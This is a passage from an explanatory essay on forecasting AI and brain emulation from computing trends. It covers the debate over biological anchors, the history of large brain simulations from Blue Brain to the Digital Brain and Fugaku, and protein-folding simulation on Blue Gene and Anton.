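Some defenders replied that computing deserves its central place because it has grown by many powers of ten over the history of AI, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, so computing is the input most likely to account for large changes. This reply weakens the comparison with energy. Developers have repeatedly obtained better models by using more computation, so they have a reason to track it that they don't have for the brain's 20 watts. But the reply doesn't show that the brain's computing power is the right point on the trend to use.

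Others said that Yudkowsky had mistaken a limit for a prediction. Epoch AI explains that training one enormous model is an unusually crude way to build transformative AI, so the date when somebody could afford it is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive. Read this way, Cotra's report implies that the real date will probably be earlier, as Yudkowsky believed. But her model also produced a median, which she said at the time was close to her own view. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy's "bad AI timelines" had controlled funding, which would matter much less if everyone had treated 2050 as a limit.

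Defenders also asked what Yudkowsky would use instead, since a method with a poor record may still be better than the alternatives. He considers it harmful to name particular years. He came closest to doing so in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030, which Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), describes as not entirely serious. Yudkowsky's general expectation of AI well before 2050 now looks better than Cotra's original median. He had expected that a new approach might bring AI sooner, but Alexander found no such change by early 2026, since AI had improved mostly through larger training runs and better versions of known methods.

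In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. In his defence, the real Moravec gave that date for a $10 million supercomputer of the necessary speed, and 2030 for a cheap machine. Yudkowsky also credits him with getting the supercomputer forecast nearly right, and says that such machines reached 10 trillion operations per second in 2008. They had reached that speed by 2004, and by 2008 the record had passed 10^15, a hundred times as much.

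With these corrections, Moravec's record is much better than it looks in the essay. He correctly expected brain-equivalent computing to become cheap in the 2020s, the same decade in which AI became able to write, program and reason well enough for wide use. Yudkowsky's charge that the method "never works" is therefore too strong.

One match is still weak evidence for the method. Moravec thought humanlike AI would follow once a $1,000 computer could run it, but companies trained the capable models of the 2020s on thousands of chips at once. He was right that cheap computing mattered, because the price of each chip helped determine when companies could afford this. If he had used Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed, 10^16, instead of his own 10^14, the same method would have given a date around 2040, and AI would have seemed to arrive early. The match supports the lower estimates only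 if AI becomes possible when a $1,000 computer reaches the brain's speed, and that assumption is disputed.

Newer forecasts leave the brain out of their calculations. Yudkowsky had accepted that a trend could help date human-level AI if someone could locate human-level AI on it without a biological analogy. The AI Futures Project tries to do this with results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. It uses these measurements to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The method still depends on a guess about how long a task an AI must be able to complete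 before it can replace a programmer, but researchers can check that guess against working systems, which Moravec and Cotra could not do with their brain-based estimates.

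## Simulating brains on supercomputers

Researchers can also test forecasts of brain emulation against working systems. Since 2005 they have used some of the world's fastest computers to simulate networks of neurons, the largest of which has as many neurons as a human brain. Yet nobody has faithfully emulated any animal's brain, even that of a worm with 302 neurons. If computer speed were the main obstacle, researchers would probably have emulated the smallest brains decades ago.

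Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish sharply between emulation, which has to reproduce a brain's inner workings, and simulation, which only has to turn the same inputs into the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The large supercomputer runs that researchers call simulations don't fit either definition well. They contain parts that work roughly like neurons and synapses, but in most cases nobody has shown that the whole network behaves like a brain.

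### How a simulation runs

The program stores a few numbers for each neuron, above all the voltage across its membrane, and some description of its connections. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. It calculates each neuron's new voltage from the old one and the signals that have arrived.
2. It checks which voltages have passed a threshold. Those neurons fire a spike, and the program resets their voltage.
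3. It delivers each spike to all the neurons that the firing neuron connects to, many of them on other processors.
4. It moves the clock forward by one step, usually 0.1 to 1 millisecond.

Most large simulations use the leaky integrate-and-fire model. A neuron's voltage drifts back towards a resting value as charge leaks out, while incoming signals push it up or down:

new V = V + (Δt/τ) × (V_rest − V + input)

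Here Δt is the length of a step and τ measures how slowly the charge leaks. If the resting voltage is −65 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds and a step lasts 1 millisecond, a neuron at −60 millivolts with no input moves a twentieth of the way back to rest in one step, to −60.25 millivolts. If the firing threshold is −50 millivolts, the neuron needs enough input to raise its voltage from −60 by 10 millivolts despite the leak.

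The length of the time step is a compromise between accuracy and computing time. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) used 1-millisecond steps to simulate a human-scale network at Fudan University in Shanghai (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*). Over one second of simulated time, the voltages differed by about 5% from those computed with steps a thousand times shorter, and the error grows in longer runs.

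The integrate-and-fire model treats the cell as a single point. A real neuron has long, branching arms, and a signal that arrives at the tip of a branch weakens and spreads out on its way to the cell body. Signals on the same branch can also affect one another. To capture this, modellers divide the cell into compartments, each with its own voltage, and calculate the current between neighbours. A detailed neuron may have hundreds of compartments, so each time step takes hundreds of times as many calculations, and more if the compartments contain several kinds of ion channel.

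### Memory and communication

Updating point neurons is easy to divide among processors because each update uses only that neuron's own numbers. Delivering the spikes is harder. Wang and Aimone (2024) explain in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that a brain has thousands of times as many synapses as neurons, so passing signals between processors soon takes more computing resources than updating the neurons.

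*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to limit this traffic. If a neuron on one graphics chip (GPU) connects to neurons on another, the second chip keeps a stand-in for that neuron and a list of its local connections. When the neuron fires, the first chip sends only a short number that identifies the stand-in, and the second chip delivers the spike to all the local targets, so one message can replace many.

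The machine still has to send an enormous number of messages. In the test network that Golosio and colleagues used, each neuron receives 11,250 connections from randomly chosen neurons. On 1,024 GPUs, a typical neuron therefore has about eleven targets on each GPU, and the machine has to send nearly every spike to every GPU. Most connections in real brains are short, which can reduce the traffic between chips, but only if the program places neighbouring neurons on the same chip.

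Adding processors stops helping beyond some point. *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks* reports that the gains levelled off at between 32 and 64 parallel processes in simulations of about a million neurons.

A rough calculation shows that arithmetic took up little of the running time of the Fudan network, which its makers call the Digital Brain. The network has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. With neurons firing about seven times a second, the synapses carry about 3.3 × 10^14 signals per second of brain time, and the simulation must update the neurons 8.6 × 10^13 times. If a signal takes 10 operations and an update takes 100, the total is about 1.2 × 10^16 operations. Wang and Aimone put the hardware at roughly a tenth of an exascale machine, or 10^17 FLOP/s, which could do that arithmetic in an eighth of a second. The run took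 65 seconds. Even if these guesses about operations are ten times too low, the chips spent nearly all their time on other things, such as fetching data, exchanging spikes and waiting for one another.

Memory also limits the size of the network. A program that stores every synapse individually must record at least each synapse's strength and the address of the neuron it leads to. Golosio and colleagues placed 2.53 billion synapses on each GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory, or about 25 bytes per synapse, including all other data. The 14,012 GPUs behind the Digital Brain have about 224 terabytes in total, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. According to Golosio and colleagues, the Digital Brain fits in this memory because it doesn't store information about individual synapses.

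Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a whole mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. They conclude that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

Simulations of detailed neurons spend more of their time on calculation and less on communication, because each processor has far more to calculate between messages. *How Big Data and High-performance Computing Drive Brain Science* describes a run of 40,000 realistic cells on 2,000 processors in which calculation took 9.8 seconds and communication took 1.3. Wang and Aimone expect that adding branching cells and learning to human-scale models could eventually make neuron calculations take the most time again. Calculation speed would then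 matter more than it does for today's largest networks.

### From Blue Brain to the Digital Brain

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain project in Lausanne in 2005, with an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. He wanted to model a column of rat cortex, about 10,000 neurons, with every cell divided into compartments. In 2015, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, by Markram and colleagues, described a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They measured only a small sample of the cells and connections and used general rules to fill in the rest. The model reproduced a range of laboratory findings without being tuned for each one. It had about three times as many neurons as the column Markram had aimed for in 2005, while the supercomputer speed record rose about 120-fold over the same ten years.

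IBM's own researchers chose size over detail. *The Cat Is out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan et al., 2009) reported a simulation of 1.6 billion point neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, more than in a cat's cortex. The simulation filled all 144 terabytes of memory on a Blue Gene/P at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and ran hundreds of times slower than real time.

Markram complained to IBM's chief technology officer that the announcement misled the public. He considered the network less complex than an ant's brain, because its neurons were points that lacked the branches, ion channels and molecules of real cells. He was right that having as many neurons as a cat doesn't make a network a cat's brain, and the same objection applies to every large point-neuron simulation since. But neither he nor anyone else has established how much of the missing detail a brain's abilities depend on.

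In 2013, researchers from Japan's RIKEN institute and Germany's Jülich Research Centre simulated 1.73 billion point neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K Computer. They connected the neurons at random because their purpose was to test the software. Simulating one second of the network's activity took 40 minutes.

Better software later allowed the K Computer to simulate larger networks. In *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019) simulated 6.04 billion neurons on it, three and a half times as many as in 2013, although the two models differ. They divided a sheet of cortex into tiles and assigned each tile to one processor. They predicted that the exascale machines of the 2020s could run realistic simulations of the whole brain. By 2022 the K Computer's successor, Fugaku, had simulated 45 billion neurons and 35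 trillion synapses, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026), which calls this the first human-scale simulation.

The Digital Brain went further by using data from a living person, the neuroscientist who led the project. Lu and colleagues scanned his brain and divided the scan into 23,863 small blocks, or voxels. They assigned neurons to each voxel in proportion to its grey matter, and used a type of scan that follows bundles of nerve fibres to estimate how likely voxels were to connect. Such scans don't reveal which way signals travel. The full network ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired thirty times a second.

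Lu and colleagues probably reached their figure of 47.8 trillion synapses by counting each connection twice, because it acts through two kinds of receptor. They gave neurons in most of the brain 1,000 inputs each and neurons in the cerebellum 100, which makes 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the stated number. Even 47.8 trillion is only about a twentieth of the quadrillion synapses that Wang and Aimone estimate for the brain, though they describe the network as having roughly a tenth.

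The researchers then tried to make the model match measurements of blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. They fitted a smaller version with 200 million neurons, and gave the full-size network synapse strengths drawn from the same distributions. While the subject rested, the model's signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. This is a weak test, because the program kept adjusting the synapses to follow the measurements. In a harder test, the subject rated how pleasant pictures were. The researchers fitted the activity of a visual region and let it spread through the rest of the model. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53. Over 30 trials, the ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings.

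These results suggest that the model's large-scale wiring carries some real information. They provide very little evidence about individual neurons, because there are about 2 billion synapses for every voxel signal, and countless settings of those synapses could produce the same signal. The model also can't learn, and it leaves out the delays before real spikes arrive.

| Year | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Times slower than real time |
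|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Blue Gene/P (IBM) | 1.6 × 10^9 | 8.9 × 10^12 | Point | Hundreds |
| 2013 | K Computer | 1.73 × 10^9 | 1.04 × 10^13 | Point | 2,400 |
| 2015 | Blue Gene/Q (Blue Brain) | 3.1 × 10^4 | 3.7 × 10^7 | Compartments | – |
| 2022 | Fugaku (human-scale) | 4.5 × 10^10 | 3.5 × 10^13 | Point | – |
| 2024 | 14,012 GPUs (Digital Brain) | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | Point | 65–119 |

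Between IBM's run and the Digital Brain, the supercomputer speed record rose about a thousandfold. The number of simulated neurons rose 54-fold, but the number of synapses rose only fivefold, and memory increased from 144 terabytes on IBM's machine to 224 on the Digital Brain's. Simulation speed improved much more than size. Compared with the K Computer run of 2013, the Digital Brain had nearly five times as many synapses and ran 37 times faster, on hardware with only about ten times the nominal speed. Much of that gain must have come from better software and from simplifications such as not storing each synapse.

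Learning is hard to study in simulations that run slower than real time. Spikes take milliseconds, but brains learn over days and months, so Wang and Aimone want simulations that run much faster than a living brain. At the Digital Brain's best speed, simulating a year of experience would take 65 years.

Forecasts of simulation size based on hardware trends have therefore done reasonably well, but the predicted dates for realistic brain simulations keep moving later. Jun Igarashi of RIKEN had projected a whole-brain simulation of a mouse in 2030 and of a non-human primate in 2040. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2024), he changed these dates to about 2034 for a mouse and about 2044 for a marmoset, with humans probably later. He cited shortages of both measurements and computing power as obstacles.

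### The Human Brain Project

Markram said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union backed his plans with the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme. *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures* quotes the invitation on the project's website to imagine "a brain and its workings being replicated on a computer".

The project's leaders knew they lacked the data for a complete model and hoped simulation would help supply it. In *The future of human cerebral cartography*, the project's proponents argued that researchers could look for general rules linking one level of the brain to another, build models from those rules and existing data, and test the models against new findings. Researchers would need far fewer measurements if a few rules explained most of the brain's organisation. The approach would not help with anything the rules failed to cover, including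 the particular connections that store one person's memories.

Many neuroscientists thought the plan premature. Hundreds signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its direction and management, and Markram lost control of the project the following year. The project then concentrated on shared data, brain atlases and software. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain in the sense Markram had promised. Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the project "fell largely flat". That is a fair judgement of the original goal, but the project also supported tools that researchers still use, including NEST, the software behind the K Computer run.

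### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest simulation to combine detailed neurons with the scale of a whole cortex ran on Fugaku in 2025. Researchers led by Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a mouse cortex, modeling 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to the university's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model has 86 connected regions and draws on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. The full-scale run used Fugaku's 158,976 nodes.

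Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds. He said that even much smaller detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time. The website of Neulite, the simulation software, lists the neurons as simplified "perisomatic" models, in which only the region around the cell body has active ion channels and the branches carry current passively.

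This detail took a lot of computing power. Golosio and colleagues ran a point-neuron model of the visual areas of a macaque's cortex with 24.2 billion synapses, almost as many as in the mouse model. Their simulation needed only 32 GPUs and ran about 15 times slower than real time. The mouse simulation used a machine well over a thousand times as fast as those GPUs combined, and took twice as long to simulate each second of brain activity.

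Even so, arithmetic speed probably did not limit the simulation on Fugaku. At the roadmap's figure of 1,200 operations per millisecond for a compartment with active channels, 9 million neurons of 300 compartments each would need about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Fugaku is more than 100 times as fast as that on LINPACK, yet the simulation ran 32 times slower than real time. There was only about one neuron for each of the 7.6 million processor cores, so coordinating the cores and handling 26 billion synapses probably took much of the time. A forecaster who divided the required operations by the machine's rated speed would have underestimated the running time by a factor of several thousand.

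Arkhipov expects simulations of larger brains to follow. He told GeekWire that a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. Each node would hold about 38,000 neurons instead of 57. If the running time grew in proportion, simulating one second of brain activity would take about six hours, although the time might grow less because the cores would be used more fully.

He also warned that a working model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate." The mouse model can't rewire itself through learning. It lacks detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. It also covers only the cortex, while a mouse's whole brain has about 70 million neurons. Arkhipov said that correcting these omissions would take much more data than researchers now have.

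### The human cortex on JUPITER

Reports of a human-scale simulation on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, show how easily a hardware estimate can be mistaken for a completed simulation. In December 2025, Golosio and colleagues described a faster way to set up large networks on GPUs. Their largest run used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. They also estimated that JUPITER could hold 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, about 87 times as many neurons as they had simulated.

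Rules at the Italian computing centre prevented larger runs, so the researchers used four GPUs to study bigger networks. Each GPU built the part of the network it would hold on a much larger machine, as though the rest existed. This test shows how much memory the network would need and how long it would take to set up, but not how fast the simulation would run, because no neurons fire. Where the researchers could compare the estimates with real runs, two of their four memory settings used more memory than estimated.

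The comparison with a human cortex is also loose. The network's connections were random, which suits a software test. Golosio and colleagues equate 3.5 × 10^13 connections with about 10% of those in the human cortex, so a network with 10^14 connections would have less than a third as many as the cortex, despite having about as many neurons.

Some press reports did not distinguish between running a network and estimating its size. Tangermann wrote in January 2026 that the team had "demonstrated" that a network matching the cortex could be scaled up and run on JUPITER. No full run appears to have been published since. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* presented four projects in mid-2026. None simulated a cortex, and the one about the brain used AI to analyse images of brain tissue.

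A full run would still be useful. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich team, says that large networks can do things that small ones can't, and researchers can only study these effects at full scale. But the physicist Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told New Scientist that even with simulations as large as the brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain."

### The worm and the fly

Simulations of small brains separate the effect of computer speed from that of other factors, because ordinary computers have long been fast enough to run them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues allow up to 4 million FLOP/s for each mouse neuron in a model with a few compartments. At that rate, simulating the worm's neurons would take 1.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The first TOP500 leader, in 1993, was about 50 times as fast.

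By then researchers also had the worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, published in 1986. They now have about ten complete ones. Models based on them can reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body, but none faithfully emulates the worm.

Hardware may have been an obstacle to emulating the worm for much longer than the first calculation suggests, because the emulation may need to track small molecules. The brain emulation roadmap gives a figure of 10^25 FLOP/s for doing this in a human brain. Scaled down by the number of neurons, that is about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the worm, a speed that the fastest supercomputer reached in 2013. Hardware is therefore no longer an obstacle even at that level of detail, but the worm still has not been emulated.

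Researchers have made impressive progress with a very simple model of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, soon after an adult fly's connectome was completed, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Every neuron follows the integrate-and-fire rule. The connectome determines which neurons each one affects and how strongly, and its predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits them.

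When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs in order to start feeding. They also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger feeding movements, and confirmed predictions in living flies. The model also identified part of the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. At 25 bytes per synapse, the whole network takes little more than a gigabyte, which fits on a laptop. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single GPU can now simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system.

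Computers had been fast enough to run the fly model for years, but the map of the fly's wiring was new. Wiring can't be the whole explanation, though, because researchers had the worm's wiring decades earlier. The worm is likely harder to model partly because many of its neurons pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of firing spikes. This makes the exact properties of each cell and synapse matter more, and a wiring diagram doesn't show them. The fly model also had to meet a lower standard than an emulation would. It predicts which neurons respond to a stimulus, whereas an emulation would have to behave like a fly, learn from experience and respond to neuromodulators.

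### The missing data

To build an emulation, researchers need a map of the brain's structure, recordings of its activity, and a way to connect the two. Zanichelli and colleagues found large gaps in all three. They also rated existing models on ten qualities, and no model did well on all ten. These criticisms come partly from people who make such models, since Arkhipov and Shiu co-wrote the report.

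To map a brain's structure, researchers slice preserved tissue into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The largest well-mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A human sample of similar size has about 16,000 identified cells, of which researchers have fully checked 104.

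Checking would overwhelm a project to map a human brain. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours checking each neuron in that sample, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. AI is rapidly reducing the time needed. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

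Electron microscope images also show little about the molecules in a synapse, which help determine how strong it is. Researchers therefore also need to record living neurons, and these recordings are even less complete. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best efforts cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and physical limits may prevent complete recordings of any mammal.

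To determine how neurons affect one another, researchers have to switch them on and off and measure what changes. Observation alone isn't enough because when two neurons fire together, one may be driving the other, or both may be responding to a third. Zanichelli and colleagues propose doing these experiments thoroughly in worms, fish and flies, so that researchers can learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Researchers could then make the same kind of predictions for larger brains that they can map but not fully record.

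Experts disagree widely about how long this will take. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports estimates of three to eight years for emulating a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. The neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of* were much less optimistic, with median dates of about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The shorter estimates come from people close to the work, who know the recent advances best but may be inclined to expect success.

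Faster computers could shorten these timelines by helping researchers collect and interpret data. AI programs already do much of the tracing that made the fly's connectome possible. The JUPITER project that NVIDIA described trained a model on 6.5 petabytes of images from 21 human brains, using 4,096 chips for under five days. The model learns how the arrangement of cells varies across the brain, and its developers want to build an AI agent that helps researchers plan experiments.

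## Protein folding as a test of the indicator

Protein folding is a better test of forecasting from hardware than brain emulation, which is unfinished, so nobody knows how much computing it will need. In 1999 IBM announced a supercomputer for studying protein folding, and IBM's researchers soon published an estimate of the operations required. The AI company DeepMind has since solved half of the problem, on hardware whose speed is public.

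A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are small molecules of 20 kinds. A gene sets their order. Most chains fold by themselves, within microseconds to minutes, into a compact shape that largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction works out this final shape from the order of the amino acids, while folding simulation follows the chain as it folds, to learn which parts form first, how long each stage takes and where the process can go wrong.

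People often confuse predicting a protein's structure with explaining how it folds, because a complete simulation would do both, with the structure as its last frame. But the structure alone reveals almost nothing about how the protein folded. The publicity for IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer confused the two problems from the start. In *Blue Gene*, Allen, Almasi and colleagues (2001) said their scientific goal was to understand the mechanisms of folding. But in IT World Canada's *Blue Gene to bridge petaflop performance*, the biologist Leo Spyracopoulos looked forward to a computer that could predict a protein's structure from its sequence.

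Neither problem can be solved by trying every possibility. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a chain has too many possible shapes to find the right one by random search. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, shapes. Checking them all at ten trillion shapes a second would take about 10^27 years. Researchers therefore had to imitate the physics that guides the chain or find patterns in proteins whose shapes they already knew.

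### Drugs, longer life and molecular machines

Transhumanists had a medical reason to care about protein folding. Drugs mostly work by attaching to proteins, and a chemist who knows a protein's shape can look for a molecule that fits it. Misfolded proteins also play a part in Alzheimer's disease, cystic fibrosis and mad cow disease, so understanding how folding fails might help people live longer. Tech Monitor reported IBM's suggestion that its new computer, Blue Gene, might be powerful enough to find cures for cancer and AIDS. Mike Hall's *Re: Blue Gene* (1999) shows that members of the Extropians mailing list, an early transhumanist forum, were already examining the design of its processors that week. Kurzweil's website, The Kurzweil Library, also covered the project in *A Talk with the Brain behind Blue Gene* (2001).

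They also hoped to build machines out of proteins. Eric Drexler, then an engineer at MIT, proposed this in his 1981 paper *Molecular engineering*. Living cells already contain protein machines that cut, copy and assemble other molecules. Drexler argued that people who could design new proteins could make devices that hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place, and then use those devices to build better ones from tougher materials. His later idea of the assembler grew out of this proposal.

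Nobody in 1981 could predict how a protein would fold, but Drexler argued that designers wouldn't need to. Natural selection favors proteins that work, whether or not chemists can predict their shapes. A designer can choose, from an enormous number of sequences, one that should fold very reliably into the desired shape. He was right about this. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold unknown in nature, and its measured structure closely matched the design. Accurate prediction of natural protein structures took another 17 years.

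### Blue Gene's 10^23 instructions

IBM announced in December 1999 that it would spend $100 million on a petaflop computer, and promised it within five years. The machine would be 500 times more powerful than the fastest of the day, according to Computerworld New Zealand. IBM wanted it for molecular dynamics, a method that treats atoms as small balls with electric charges. The program stores every atom's position, adds up the forces on it from the other atoms, moves it slightly and starts again. A common version of the rule for one step is

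new position = 2 × position − previous position + (force/mass) × Δt²

where Δt is the length of the step. The step has to be much shorter than the fastest motion in the molecule. A bond to a hydrogen atom vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds (10^-14 seconds), so a step can last only a femtosecond or two. Folding takes at least a billion times as long.

IBM's researchers estimated the work for a typical protein surrounded by water. Techglimpse's *IBM's Blue Gene exploring Protein Folding mystery* reproduces their figures:

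- 100 microseconds of folding ÷ 1 femtosecond per step = 10^11 steps
- 32,000 atoms, each affected by all the others = about 10^9 interactions per step
- 10^11 steps × 10^9 interactions × 1,000 instructions = 10^23 instructions

At 10^15 instructions per second, that takes 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years. The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are debatable. Squaring 32,000 gives 10^9, but this counts every pair of atoms twice. Most programs also calculate forces directly only between atoms within about a nanometre of each other, and use a grid to approximate the forces from distant charges. In water, an atom has roughly 400 neighbours that close, which makes six or seven million pairs instead of a billion.

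On the other hand, 100 microseconds may be much too short a time to simulate. Only unusually fast proteins fold that quickly, and many take between a millisecond and a second, which is ten to ten thousand times as long. Folding is also partly random, so one run reveals little about the typical route.

By 2001, IBM's estimate of the computing time needed per simulated microsecond had risen about thirtyfold since the launch. C2 Wiki's *Blue Gene* gives the original plan as simulating a protein of 300 amino acids, with a billion forces and a trillion steps, in about one year. A trillion femtosecond steps make a millisecond. By 2001 the researchers expected to need three years for a tenth of that, on a machine of the same planned speed. The number of instructions allowed for each force had risen from about 30 to 1,000.

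Measurements on a real machine fell between the two. Germain and Feller simulated a system of 43,222 atoms on 16,384 nodes of Blue Gene/L, the first large model in the series, at a rate of 50 nanoseconds a day. At that rate, 100 microseconds would take five and a half years. That is surprisingly fast for nodes with a combined theoretical speed of only about 92 teraflops, less than a tenth of a petaflop. By the 2001 method of counting, the same job would have taken about 64 years. Better algorithms and longer time steps explain the difference.

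More processors could not have shortened the five and a half years by much. Each step starts from the positions that the previous step produced, so a computer can divide the atoms among processors but must compute the steps in order. With 16,384 nodes there were already fewer than three atoms per node, and the nodes had to exchange positions and forces at every step. *Blue Matter* (Fitch, Rayshubskiy and colleagues, 2006) reports speeds above 1,000 steps a second and describes this as approaching the effective limits of dividing up the work. At 1,000 steps a second, 10^11 steps take just over three years on any number of processors.

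This matters for the indicator because a machine with ten times as many processors would score nearly ten times as high on LINPACK but would simulate hardly any more of a small protein's motion in a day.

### What IBM's machines did instead

In an interview for *Blue Gene/L takes Linux to the top of supercomputing* (King, 2005), David Turek, IBM's vice president for high-end computing, admitted to a little deception at the launch. IBM had never meant to build only a protein-folding machine. It chose folding because "we needed an application that everybody could understand" and because interest in the life sciences was high. *IBM gears up to gene challenge* (Crease, 2003) had already reported that IBM was recruiting users from climate research, finance, weapons research and earthquake prediction. The deception was mild, since Allen and colleagues openly listed new computer designs as their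 second goal.

The largest Blue Gene/L, which passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, went to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is responsible for the physics of American nuclear weapons. Its scientists planned to study the strength of materials, turbulence and the behaviour of atoms in metals. A group from Chicago used a prototype to simulate exploding stars, and Dutch astronomers ordered a smaller machine for a radio telescope. A Tokyo institute also took a Blue Gene/L to work on protein structures, according to Datamation, and IBM scientists simulated rhodopsin, a light-sensing protein in the eye, and the effects of single mutations on misfolding.

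Some scientists doubted at the time that speed was the obstacle. The US Department of Energy asked JASON, a group of academics who advise the government, whether biology needed bigger computers. *High Performance Biocomputation* (Meiron, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), the group's report, distinguished capability, the most power available for a single job, from capacity, the total power available for many separate jobs. JASON found a clear need for capacity, but judged that capability was "presently not a key limiting factor" in any field it examined. It expected heavy spending on existing computer designs to bring only small gains in simulating large molecular machines, and called instead for new algorithms, theory and kinds of computer.

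### Anton's milliseconds

The new kind of computer came from David Shaw, a computer scientist who had made a fortune in hedge funds. His company, D. E. Shaw Research, designed a chip that could do little except molecular dynamics. Each chip had circuits that calculated the force between two atoms every clock cycle, without fetching and decoding general-purpose instructions. The company's first machine, Anton, began work in 2008 with 512 of these chips.

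Anton simulated about 17 microseconds a day for a system of 23,558 atoms. That is 340 times the rate on Blue Gene/L, although Germain and Feller's system was nearly twice as large. Anton took about 13 microseconds to compute each 2.5-femtosecond step, while Blue Gene/L took more than 3 milliseconds per step. Simulating a millisecond would take two months on Anton and 55 years on Blue Gene/L.

In 2010 Shaw and colleagues published a simulation of just over a millisecond in the motion of BPTI, a protein of 58 amino acids. The protein was already folded at the start, and it moved between a few distinct shapes, staying in each for a long time. The first such simulation of any protein, in 1977, followed the same molecule for about 9 picoseconds. The new run was a hundred million times longer. The 2010 paper also described two 100-microsecond runs in which a smaller protein, a 35-amino-acid version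 of the WW domain, folded and unfolded several times by much the same route.

A year later, Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues at the company simulated twelve proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids for between 100 microseconds and a millisecond each. All twelve folded by themselves into shapes close to the measured ones, and the runs contained more than 400 foldings and unfoldings. The overall layout of the chain formed early. Most of the proteins followed one main route, and the pieces that formed first tended to be those that already appeared occasionally in the unfolded chain.

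This was the result promised in Blue Gene's publicity, at least for small proteins. The researchers had picked proteins that fold unusually fast, and the average human protein is much larger, with several hundred amino acids. Still, the same force equations worked for all twelve proteins, which nobody could have checked without such long runs.

Later simulations on the same computer showed why more speed would not have been enough. In 2012 Alpan Raval and colleagues used Anton to try to improve rough structure predictions for 24 proteins, with runs of at least 100 microseconds. In most cases the protein drifted away from its true shape, even when the run began there. The researchers attributed this drift to small errors in the equations for the forces. A longer simulation can't correct those errors, because it uses the same equations.

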